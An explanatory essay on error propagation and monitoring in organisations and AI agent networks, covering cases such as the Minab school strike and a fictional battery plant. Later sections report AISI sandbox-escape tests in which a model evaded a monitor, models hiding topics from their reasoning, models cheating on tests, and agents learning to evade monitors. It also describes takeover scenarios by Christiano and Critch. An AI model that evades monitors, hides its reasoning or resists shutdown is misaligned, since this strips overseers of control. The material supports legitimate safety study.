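On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. There has been no final count (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

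The site had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. US databases kept listing it as a military site. This seed error is unusual because the entry was probably right when an analyst made it and became wrong when the site changed. A perfect lineage would have led back to a genuine observation, and only the date of that observation would have revealed the error.

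According to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, plenty of evidence contradicted the target record. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw them. The separation of the warning from the target record is a literal example of Turner's scattered information.

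How much AI contributed is disputed. The military entered the site, along with many others, into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps select targets. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven too heavily and had expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

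Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on conversations with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The site was probably on a target list long before anyone used AI on it.

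These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. An outdated record would have been dangerous with or without Maven, and relying on software for a check it doesn't do is a human mistake. The officials' account suggests that users thought the system was checking the age of the records, while the supplier thought its customer was. Sah and Stiglitz's model of approvals in series predicts that a reviewer becomes less strict when somebody else also checks. If the officials are right, some reviewers in the Minab case relied on a second check that didn't exist.

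There were also fewer people to check targets. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff in recent years, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. They would not necessarily have saved the school, because software can compare only the records it can reach, and the analyst's 2019 remarks were stored elsewhere.

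Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States had hit a school, and officials understood the cause within days, according to a source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Findings have taken much longer to reach the public. Independent investigators gave their results to Central Command in April, according to a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an event. Members of Congress demanded the findings the same month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, according to Torpey, the full report had been nearly complete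 for months but was still unreleased.

The only public official report, by a UN fact-finding mission, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which is consistent with the outdated record. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by acting recklessly about the risk of hitting civilians. The US government rejects the report. The evidence about how the record stayed wrong for so long still comes from anonymous sources, and officials who were close to the failure may have reasons to stress the software or the old data.

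### How long the errors lasted

The table compares the delays. It counts from the seed error chosen above in each case, until people who could act recognised the error.

| Case | Detection delay | What happened in the meantime | How long known contrary evidence lay unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | At most 5 days | Over 4 million trades | 1.5 hours before trading began |
| Horizon | About 20 years | About 1,000 convictions | At least 9 years |
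| Door plug | 108 days | About 150 flights | 108 days |
| Chinese ship | Unclear | A planned boarding | Unclear |
| Minab | About 10 years or more | One strike, over 150 deaths | About 7 years |

The delays range from days to decades, and their length indicates little about how much harm an error did. Knight's error had no effect until the market opened, then cost $460 million that morning. The wrong record in Minab caused no harm for a decade, then did all its harm in one morning. Horizon's bugs harmed people throughout the delay. The number of wrong decisions is also a poor guide to the harm. Knight's error led to millions of trades but no deaths, while the harm in Minab came from a single wrong entry that led to one wrong target.

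The delays in the table also depend on the chosen starting point. Knight's delay is seven years if counted from the untested change of 2005. Turner's incubation period has the same weakness, because it begins when events first depart from accepted beliefs, and an investigator can nearly always find an earlier departure.

The last column is more consistent. In all four cases where we can tell, a person or system inside the organisation had registered evidence of the error before the failure, or long before the organisation admitted it. Wang and colleagues found the same in 72% of their failed AI agent runs. People and AI agents seem to fail alike in this respect. But both findings come from looking back at known failures, which makes evidence of the error easier to see.

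### Hindsight bias

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century. Readers who didn't know how it ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Fischhoff told other readers that the British had won, and they judged from the same description that the chance had been 57%. This is **hindsight bias**, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened.

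Knowing the outcome affects how even experts judge the care that led to it. In 1991, Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care given in a set of real cases. Some read that the patient had recovered from the injury, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. The share who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent, although the care was the same.

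How strong a warning Knight's 97 emails gave the staff depended on how often such messages came and meant nothing. The warning looks plainer to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30. Suppose, for illustration, that a similar burst of emails arrived on one normal morning in ten, and that a serious fault occurred on one morning in 1,000 and always caused a burst. After any given burst, the chance of a serious fault would be only about 1%, so someone who read the emails and went back to other work would usually have been right.

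Knight's staff could reasonably have thought that a warning was probably nothing, but they may still have been wrong to ignore it. A 1% chance of losing $460 million is an expected loss of $4.6 million, far more than it costs to have an engineer look at a server. A fair investigator has to compare the loss that a warning could have been expected to prevent, given what was known that day, with the cost of following it up.

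In the door plug case, a warning light for the aircraft's pressurisation system was a false clue. It had come on three times in the month before the accident, and reporters connected it with the panel that blew out under pressure. The NTSB's chair cautioned at once that the two might be unrelated. Any aircraft with a few months of service has had some faults, and after an accident each of them looks like a warning sign.

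The same goes for the analyst's remarks about Minab, which would be more damning if analysts had left notes on only a handful of sites than if the unconnected system held tens of thousands of notes, most of them trivial. In that second case, the fault would lie more with whoever kept the notes separate from the targets than with anyone who failed to read one.

All 84 of the reports Turner studied concerned accidents that had happened, so they cannot show on their own that incubation periods predict disasters. A company that never has a disaster may also ignore letters, keep outdated rules and have staff watching the wrong danger. To test the prediction, researchers would have to compare such companies with those that had disasters, using only what was on record beforehand.

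### Why accident reports cannot give a catch rate

Suppose one factory makes 1,000 serious errors a year and catches 990 of them, while another makes 20 and catches 10. Each has ten accidents. Investigators at either factory would find that every check had failed in all ten cases, and their reports might be almost identical. The reports wouldn't show that the first factory catches 99% of its errors and the second only half, because they cover only the errors that led to accidents.

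Near misses show some of the errors that were caught before they caused an accident. The Chinese ship is one, but the public knows about it only because four people talked to CNN. An error that an analyst at the next desk corrects doesn't reach the news. The FAA's repeated findings on parts removal are better evidence, since they show that inspectors at Renton did catch some lapses of this kind, but they don't show how many went uncaught.

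Inspecting every unit, including those that haven't failed, comes closest to giving an error rate. After the door plug accident, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft until their plugs had been inspected, which took four to eight hours per aircraft. Alaska and United Airlines found loose parts on some of them. Those inspections could show how common the problem was across a whole fleet, which studying only the damaged aircraft could not.

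The delays in the table are also a biased sample. The table omits errors that somebody caught within an hour, because they caused no accident, so the typical delay is probably much shorter than those listed. It also omits recent errors that will take many years to surface, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the serious errors made with AI agents surface within a year and the other half take twenty years, about as long as Horizon's did. Organisations have used such agents widely for only a couple of years, so every error known today would belong to the fast half, and the average delay would appear to be a few months.

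## Tests of monitoring that could catch an error earlier

Unlike an accident report, a test can show what share of errors a check catches, because the tester knows where the errors are. The results depend heavily on what the check compares the work with.

### Tracking claims from agent to agent

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in teams of AI agents, then tested a defence in which a program reads each message between agents before passing it on.

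1. An AI model splits the message into single claims, such as "the cooling pause is four seconds".
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the claims the program has already confirmed. The program stores these in a "lineage graph", with the source and time of each claim and its links to others.
3. If a claim follows from confirmed claims, it passes. If it contradicts them, the program returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.
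4. If a claim does neither, it counts as uncertain. The program either forwards it with a warning tag or first looks it up in a reference collection.

The program has three settings, which differ in how many uncertain claims it looks up. The table also includes agents that reviewed their own work before sending it. Tokens and time are averages per usable, error-free result.

| Method | Uncertain claims looked up | Runs with no error in the final product | Tokens | Seconds |
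|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review only | – | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Speed | None | 89% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | Those from coordinators and summarisers | 93% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | All | 94% | 57,600 | 218 |

The 89% is an average over three teams and three ways of wording the false claim. In the worst combination of team and wording, where the claim was presented as company policy, the Speed setting protected only 58% of runs. A third of the tests used plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without protection. Leaving these out lowers the average for the Speed setting to about 86%.

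Most of the benefit came from blocking messages. When Xie and colleagues let the program flag false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% when they used no protection at all. Flagging alone still used about 35,000 tokens per run. A filter can also block too much. A rival filter that judged whole messages kept the error out of 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable result.

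The program is only as reliable as the reference claims it checks messages against. In these tests, the researchers collected those claims themselves. At the fictional battery plant, the obvious source would be the plant's settings, which contain the wrong limit of 95 °C. The program would therefore confirm that limit, and if an agent had read the test report and wrote the correct "85 °C", the program would return the message for correction.

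Simple origin tags take less work. Reid and colleagues argue that they would have helped in the AI Village, where agents spent days looking for an invented contact list. A tag showing who made the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished an agent's empty file from a real export. This is plausible, but nobody has rerun the case with tags.

### Finding the agent that failed

When a team's output is visibly bad, somebody has to decide which agent to repair. The agent whose output changed most may not be at fault, because it may have produced nothing useful only because its input was useless. Yu and colleagues use a variant of their REPA model to subtract the damage caused by an agent's input.

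Suppose a research agent stops working and sends an empty note to an analyst, who then also delivers nothing. Each has lost all its output, which counts as a loss of 1. If earlier tests showed that 90% of a loss at the research agent carries over to the analyst, the analyst's unexplained loss is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The research agent's unexplained loss is still 1, so the research agent is the one to repair.

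Yu and colleagues tested REPA by telling the first agent in a team to return only a placeholder. REPA identified the disabled agent in 77% of trials, compared with 43% for a method that used only local changes. Its false positive rate was 5%, compared with 23% for the other method.

In another experiment, the researchers disabled one or two agents and allowed only one to be repaired. The damaged teams answered about 17% of questions correctly. Repairing the agent that REPA chose raised this to about 31%, close to the 32% that undamaged teams achieved.

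The model can also help choose which agent should receive good evidence. Giving retrieved documents to one agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving them to every agent used far more tokens, and compared with giving them to one agent, it was more accurate for one of the three models tested, slightly more accurate for another and slightly less accurate for the third.

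To locate a fault, REPA needs a healthy run of the same team on the same question for comparison, which an organisation may not have. The trials behind the 77% used one model and always disabled the same agent. More importantly, the AI judge checked only whether an agent had delivered something substantive, and counted wrong answers as normal output. REPA would therefore miss a planning agent that had copied the wrong weld limit into a complete set of instructions, though it might find one that had crashed.

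### Checking samples against measurements and originals

For errors that the whole network shares, Reid and colleagues recommend "external re-grounding", which means periodically checking the facts that agents rely on against ground truth.

A random sample can show how common errors are. If 1% of items are wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen item is correct is 0.99, and the chance that n items are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299. **Someone who checks about 300 random items and finds no error can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.** The sample size needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items.

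The calculation assumes that the check never misses a wrong item. If it misses one in five, the sample has to grow from 299 to 373. The check must also measure the right thing. For example, comparing 300 battery packs with the plant's own instructions would not reveal an error in those instructions.

Even a physical test can be a poor choice if it looks for failures instead of their cause. In the battery example, the excess heat eventually makes one cell in 10,000 fail. A sample of 300 cells has only a 3% chance of including one of those cells. A sample of 300 whole packs has a 95% chance of including a pack that contains one, but that pack might work normally for months. The excess heat is much easier to find because it affects every pack. Comparing a few temperature readings with the test report would reveal it.

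Random sampling is also inefficient for finding one wrong entry. If the plant has 2,000 settings and someone traces a random 300 back to their sources, they have only a 15% chance of checking the weld limit. It makes more sense to check every setting that affects safety and sample the rest.

### Planting errors on purpose

A manager can test how often a reviewer misses errors by planting some and counting how many get through. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using a method called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport learns how often screeners catch such images, and screeners get practice with threats they rarely see otherwise.

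People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. In laboratory tests, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses afterwards. This is the best experimental support for inserting fake threats into the images that screeners check.

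There is less evidence from working airports, partly because they keep their detection rates secret. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though US screeners already worked with fake threat images projected onto baggage X-rays. At least one mock bomb was taped to a tester's back, where no baggage X-ray would show it. A good score on planted errors is weak evidence that monitors will catch errors of a different kind.

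Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, and also reports 70 real ones. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate, there are about 100 in total, and about 30 are still undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 40% of real errors, there are 175 in total, and 105 remain. Even if the assumption holds, 50 planted errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly lie between 56% and 81%, which puts the total between about 87 and 125.

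The same method works for AI checkers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models cheating in tests. Its staff ran the monitor on cheating they had already identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor might have missed other cases, they reported its counts as minimums.

Reid and colleagues suggest adding known bad outputs and replays of near misses to human reviewers' normal approval queue. An organisation can then track the share of these that reviewers catch, along with the number of approvals per hour. If reviewers have too much to do, the organisation should slow the agents down or add reviewers. The suggestion follows from what is known about fatigue and automation bias, but Reid and colleagues report no trial of it.

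Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and one that nobody removes becomes a seed error. The organisation therefore needs a list of planted errors that the reviewers and agents can't see, and someone has to remove each one before it leaves the organisation.

### Staged release, halts and recalls

Some controls limit the damage from an error without finding it. In a staged release, for example, a change first goes to a small part of the network. If the battery plant had used the new weld limit on only one line for six weeks while the other two kept their old settings, 8,400 packs would have received the wrong treatment instead of 25,200.

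If nobody had tested the packs during those weeks, however, the limit would then have gone to all three lines. By the time customers' packs failed after four months, the plant would have made 55,200 packs to the wrong limit, only 23% fewer than the original 72,000. A trial period therefore needs a test that can show the damage before the period ends. Staging makes this test easier, because engineers can compare new packs with others made in the same weeks under the old settings.

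An automatic halt stops work when a measurement crosses a threshold. At Knight Capital, a halt after one minute of abnormal trading would probably have prevented most of the $460 million loss.

False alarms limit how sensitive a halt can be. At 600 packs a day, an alarm that sounds falsely once in 10,000 packs would stop the battery plant about 22 times a year. If real faults occur twice a year and the alarm catches both, only one halt in 12 is justified. After finding nothing 11 times, staff may restart the line without looking for a fault. Each restart can also introduce new mistakes, for example in packs that were half welded when the line stopped.

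Reid and colleagues point out that when somebody stops a coordinating agent, the agents it launched can keep running. They recommend that the shutdown signal pass down to all of them, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

Automated repair carries a larger risk. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when software breaks down and to call a person only if they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but worries that agents will try to fix a fault they don't understand. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents kept making more. This is a forecast rather than a test result, but human repairs have gone wrong in a similar way. Knight's staff spread the error to seven healthy servers when they removed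 the new code. A cautious rule would let agents make only changes they can reverse, and only a fixed number of them before a person takes over.

When an organisation recalls items it has already sent out, the number it has to recall depends on its lineage records. If the battery plant recorded which limit applied to each pack, it could recall only the 72,000 affected packs, of which about 700 would otherwise fail. Without that record, it would also have to recall unaffected packs made before the change. A recall can't help where the harm is immediate, as when an agent deletes a database and its backups in nine seconds.

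### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this reasoning while they work. If an agent writes "the report won't open, so I'll assume 95", a monitor could stop the error before it reaches anyone else. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in this method alongside others, but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, along with unauthorised actions, among the things monitors may need to detect.

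Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence for monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI oversight might change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

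The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

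AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

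The mathematics result matters most for ordinary errors. An agent has no reason to hide an honest mistake, but if it can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything down, the mistake may never appear in the text. AISI still considers monitoring useful, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

At the battery plant, reading the planning agent's reasoning would probably not have caught the error. The agent would have written, correctly, that the plant's settings gave a limit of 95 °C, and a monitor that couldn't see the test report would have had no reason to object.

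Reid and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does. They advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training, because an agent rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to evade it.

### Australian guidance and European law

The report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, makes no policy recommendations. It offers organisations a list of "selected controls" and says who is able to apply each one. Besides those already described, the main ones for spreading errors are:

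- logs of every agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, with a separate identity for each running copy
- structured forms for passing on work, so that a missing fact shows up as an empty field
- saved states and a period in which people can cancel an action
- tests of the whole system with deliberately corrupted messages, to see whether it contains or amplifies the fault

Reid and colleagues cite one study that supports checking the start of a chain most carefully. In a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of the errors they received. Reid and colleagues also consider what happens when the battery plant's agents place orders with a supplier's agents. Each company's logs stop at its own boundary, and the plant can't cancel a binding order on its own, so the companies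 have to agree beforehand on shared records and a way to reverse mistakes.

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

- **Logs.** Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
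- **Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use.
- **Incident reports.** Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties are mostly still to come. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed key obligations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The chapter on monitoring and incident reports has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but Articles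 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the later dates. Most of the technical standards are also unfinished. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Keeping logs for six months would cover the battery plant's four-month delay and the 108 days of the Boeing door plug case, but six months is far too short for errors like Horizon's. The battery plant's planning agent and inspector may not count as high-risk, since neither is a component of the finished pack. The welding robots come under separate machinery rules, which the Omnibus also changed (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so the AI Act's dates don't automatically apply to them.

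### A monitoring plan for the battery plant

Suppose the plant introduces each new weld limit on one line for six weeks, at 200 packs a day, and uses the following checks. The table shows when each check would have caught the wrong limit on its own.

| Check | When it catches the 95 °C limit | Packs welded by then |
|---|---|---|
| A second person enters the limit from the test report, and software compares the two entries | Before production | 0 |
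| Claim tracking with the test report as the trusted source | Before production | 0 |
| Temperature sensor with an alarm at the report's limit | After about 70 minutes | 10 |
| Monthly planted pack, heated to 90 °C | Within 30 days | Up to 6,000 |
| Six-week ageing test against cells made under the old settings | After about six weeks | About 8,400 |
| Claim tracking with the plant's settings as the trusted source | Never | – |
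| Alarm on the inspector's reject rate | Never | – |
| Monitor that reads the planning agent's reasoning but not the report | Probably never | – |

The second entry takes the least work of these checks and should be done first. It takes a few minutes per limit and catches an error unless both people misread the report in the same way. The second person mustn't see the first entry, because someone who has just read "95" is more likely to see 95 in a badly printed report.

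The sensor alarm should sound when the average peak temperature of ten packs exceeds 85 °C. On a healthy line, cells peak at about 83 °C and single readings vary by about 2 °C, so roughly one reading in six would exceed 85 °C by chance. The average of ten packs would exceed it only about once in 1,300 times, which means one false alarm every two months on one line. With the wrong limit, the average would be about 93 °C, and the alarm would almost certainly sound after the first ten packs.

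An engineer tests the AI inspector by planting a pack heated to 90 °C, which is above the limit in the test report but within the limit on the inspector's checklist. When the inspector passes the pack, the engineer knows that the checklist is wrong. This works only if the engineer takes the limit from the report. An engineer who relied on the checklist would heat the pack to perhaps 100 °C, the inspector would reject it, and everyone would conclude that the inspection was sound.

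The ageing test is expensive and takes six weeks. Engineers would charge and discharge cells in a warm chamber and compare their loss of capacity with that of cells from the other two lines. If the heat slightly damages every cell, the difference should show in the averages long before individual packs fail, though smaller damage would take more cells to detect. The plant should still run the test, because every other successful check relies on the test report, and if the laboratory had printed 95 °C by mistake, only the ageing test could find the error before customers did.

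## Arguments about whether such errors could cause a catastrophe

Suppose every maker of car batteries used the fictional plant's wrong weld limit, and together they built ten million packs a year. After four months they would have built about 3.3 million faulty packs, and about 33,000 of them would fail. This would mean an enormous recall, some fires and perhaps some deaths, but people would notice the failures, replace the packs and carry on. A bigger error of this kind does more damage, but the damage is still repairable.

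The most serious fears are about existential risk, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines as the potential for human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. An accident that kills thousands of people is also a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and arguing that errors could cause one requires far fewer assumptions. Anyone who argues that errors could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe has to explain both how the damage would spread and why nobody could repair it.

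### A shock that sets off other failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a local shock could bring down one automated system after another:

1. Society comes to depend on AI systems so heavily that people couldn't cope if many failed at once.
2. Some of these systems seek influence for its own sake. Training doesn't remove them, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence.
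3. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack creates conditions unlike those in the systems' training, and a few of them fail.
4. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail too. Frightened people add mistakes of their own.
5. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from securing their position than from cooperating, and people can't get rid of them.

Failures can spread through this chain without bad intent, so an ordinary seed error could contribute to the spread. The influence-seeking systems that remain afterwards make the damage permanent, and Christiano calls them the key difference from a normal accident. Without them, a terrible breakdown would still follow from the argument, but it would be unclear why people couldn't rebuild.

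Christiano also worries that people who fix small failures promptly may never experience the medium-sized ones that would persuade them to act. But such warnings don't always help. After losing $7.5 million in 2011, Knight Capital still lacked the controls that would have limited its far larger loss the next year.

In the comments on the post that describes this scenario, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that a world halfway to disaster would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and reverse most of the damage, while people who had lost that ability would go on to lose nearly all control.

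Kasirzadeh reaches a similar collapse without systems that seek influence:

1. Many separate AI systems do limited harm, for example by spreading disinformation, opening security holes or destroying jobs.
2. The harm spreads through the links between economic, political and military systems.
3. Different harms reinforce one another. People who no longer trust the news, for instance, are harder to organise in an emergency.
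4. As the damage builds up, society becomes worse at repairing it.
5. A shock that a healthy society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

In one scenario set in 2040, errors worsen a disaster that a deliberate attack starts. A cyberattack on power grids on three continents causes blackouts that crash the financial markets, and years of faked media hinder attempts to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems grow worse under the unusual conditions and spread to hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts then turn into larger wars.

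Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can disrupt the whole world within months, but not that it can cause irreversible collapse, since trade and daily life largely recovered. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work, and says that researchers still need to test models of the feedback against historical data and experiments. Until they do, nobody can tell how close society is to such a threshold, or whether there is one.

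### Drift without a seed error

Both of these arguments include a moment when things visibly break. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of automated companies in which there may be no such moment until it is too late:

1. Companies that automate their management work faster and more cheaply, so their competitors have to follow.
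2. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, too quickly for regulators to understand what they are doing.
3. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm.
4. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve human needs, people depend on them and can't shut them down.
5. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

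Critch tells the story in four versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed, as they are in the first. In the fastest, trading programs are covering the Earth with factories by early in their second year. All four end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so stopping a single company would achieve little.

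Lineage records would help little here, because an investigator could trace every decision to its source and find that each was reasonable for the company that made it.

The owners' behaviour is the weakest part of the story. If each company's software did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to protect the air and water they need. So either the software no longer does what they want, or they all see the danger but can't agree to slow down, because the first to do so would lose business. Fishing fleets have sometimes depleted fish stocks for the second reason, but at other times they have agreed on quotas. Researchers could measure how much a company would lose by keeping people in charge.

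Critch's "flash war" scenario is much closer to the errors in accident reports. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each has promised to answer an attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. The weapons fire automatically in one version, while in the other, officers receive the false report and follow their public instructions to retaliate. Putting a person between the system and the weapons makes no difference if that person has only the system's report and an order to act on it.

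This is the shortest route from one seed error to mass death. It needs no long cascade because the weapons already exist and are ready to use. Critch points out that the promise to retaliate matters as much as the malfunction. Governments could change that promise without making any AI system more accurate.

### Larger, faster and denser networks

Hammond and colleagues expect three changes as AI agents replace people in networks. Networks may grow larger because agents are easy to copy, and faster because agents pass on information and act more quickly than people. They may also become denser, since a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner.

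Speed matters most when an error is already growing. If the number of wrong decisions doubles at each stage, one wrong decision becomes about a million after 20 stages. A manager has 20 days to step in if each stage takes a person a day, but only 20 minutes if each stage takes an agent a minute.

A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found a similar pattern in a simulated network of up to a million agents. One manipulated image spread harmful instructions to the whole network, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. However, attackers had designed the image to spread, which is not true of an ordinary mistake.

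Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of ordinary mistakes using 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Both models are long out of date, and a humorous rewrite may simply leave facts out. The test supports the claim that information decays along a chain, but it gives little evidence about how much harm follows.

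Agents that run on the same model share flaws and depend on the same updates. Hammond and colleagues warn that a single update could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that when such agents fail together, a supervisor can mistake the failure for success, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion.

It is hard to calculate where such errors would lead. Hadfield and Koh point out that economists' models of cascading failure usually start from a full description of how each participant learns and decides. Nobody has that description for AI agents in unfamiliar conditions, such as a crisis.

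### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains its two main terms. A system has **interactive complexity** if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. It has **tight coupling** if a change in one part quickly affects many others.

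Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices don't solve this, because they add parts that can interact too. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" and concluded that people shouldn't build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

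Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, such as those running air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on this research, describes the best of these organisations as "nearly error free" despite doing risky work under time pressure. The researchers credited habits such as constantly watching for possible failures, being reluctant to accept simple explanations, and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

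*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both sides. Perrow's classification puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. It ranks manufacturing low, yet many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have based some ratings on a rough idea of how often each industry has accidents, which would make his argument circular.

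The absence of accidental nuclear detonations is only limited evidence that they are unlikely. If they happened at random once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 years. A clean record therefore can't establish how likely the rarest and worst accidents are.

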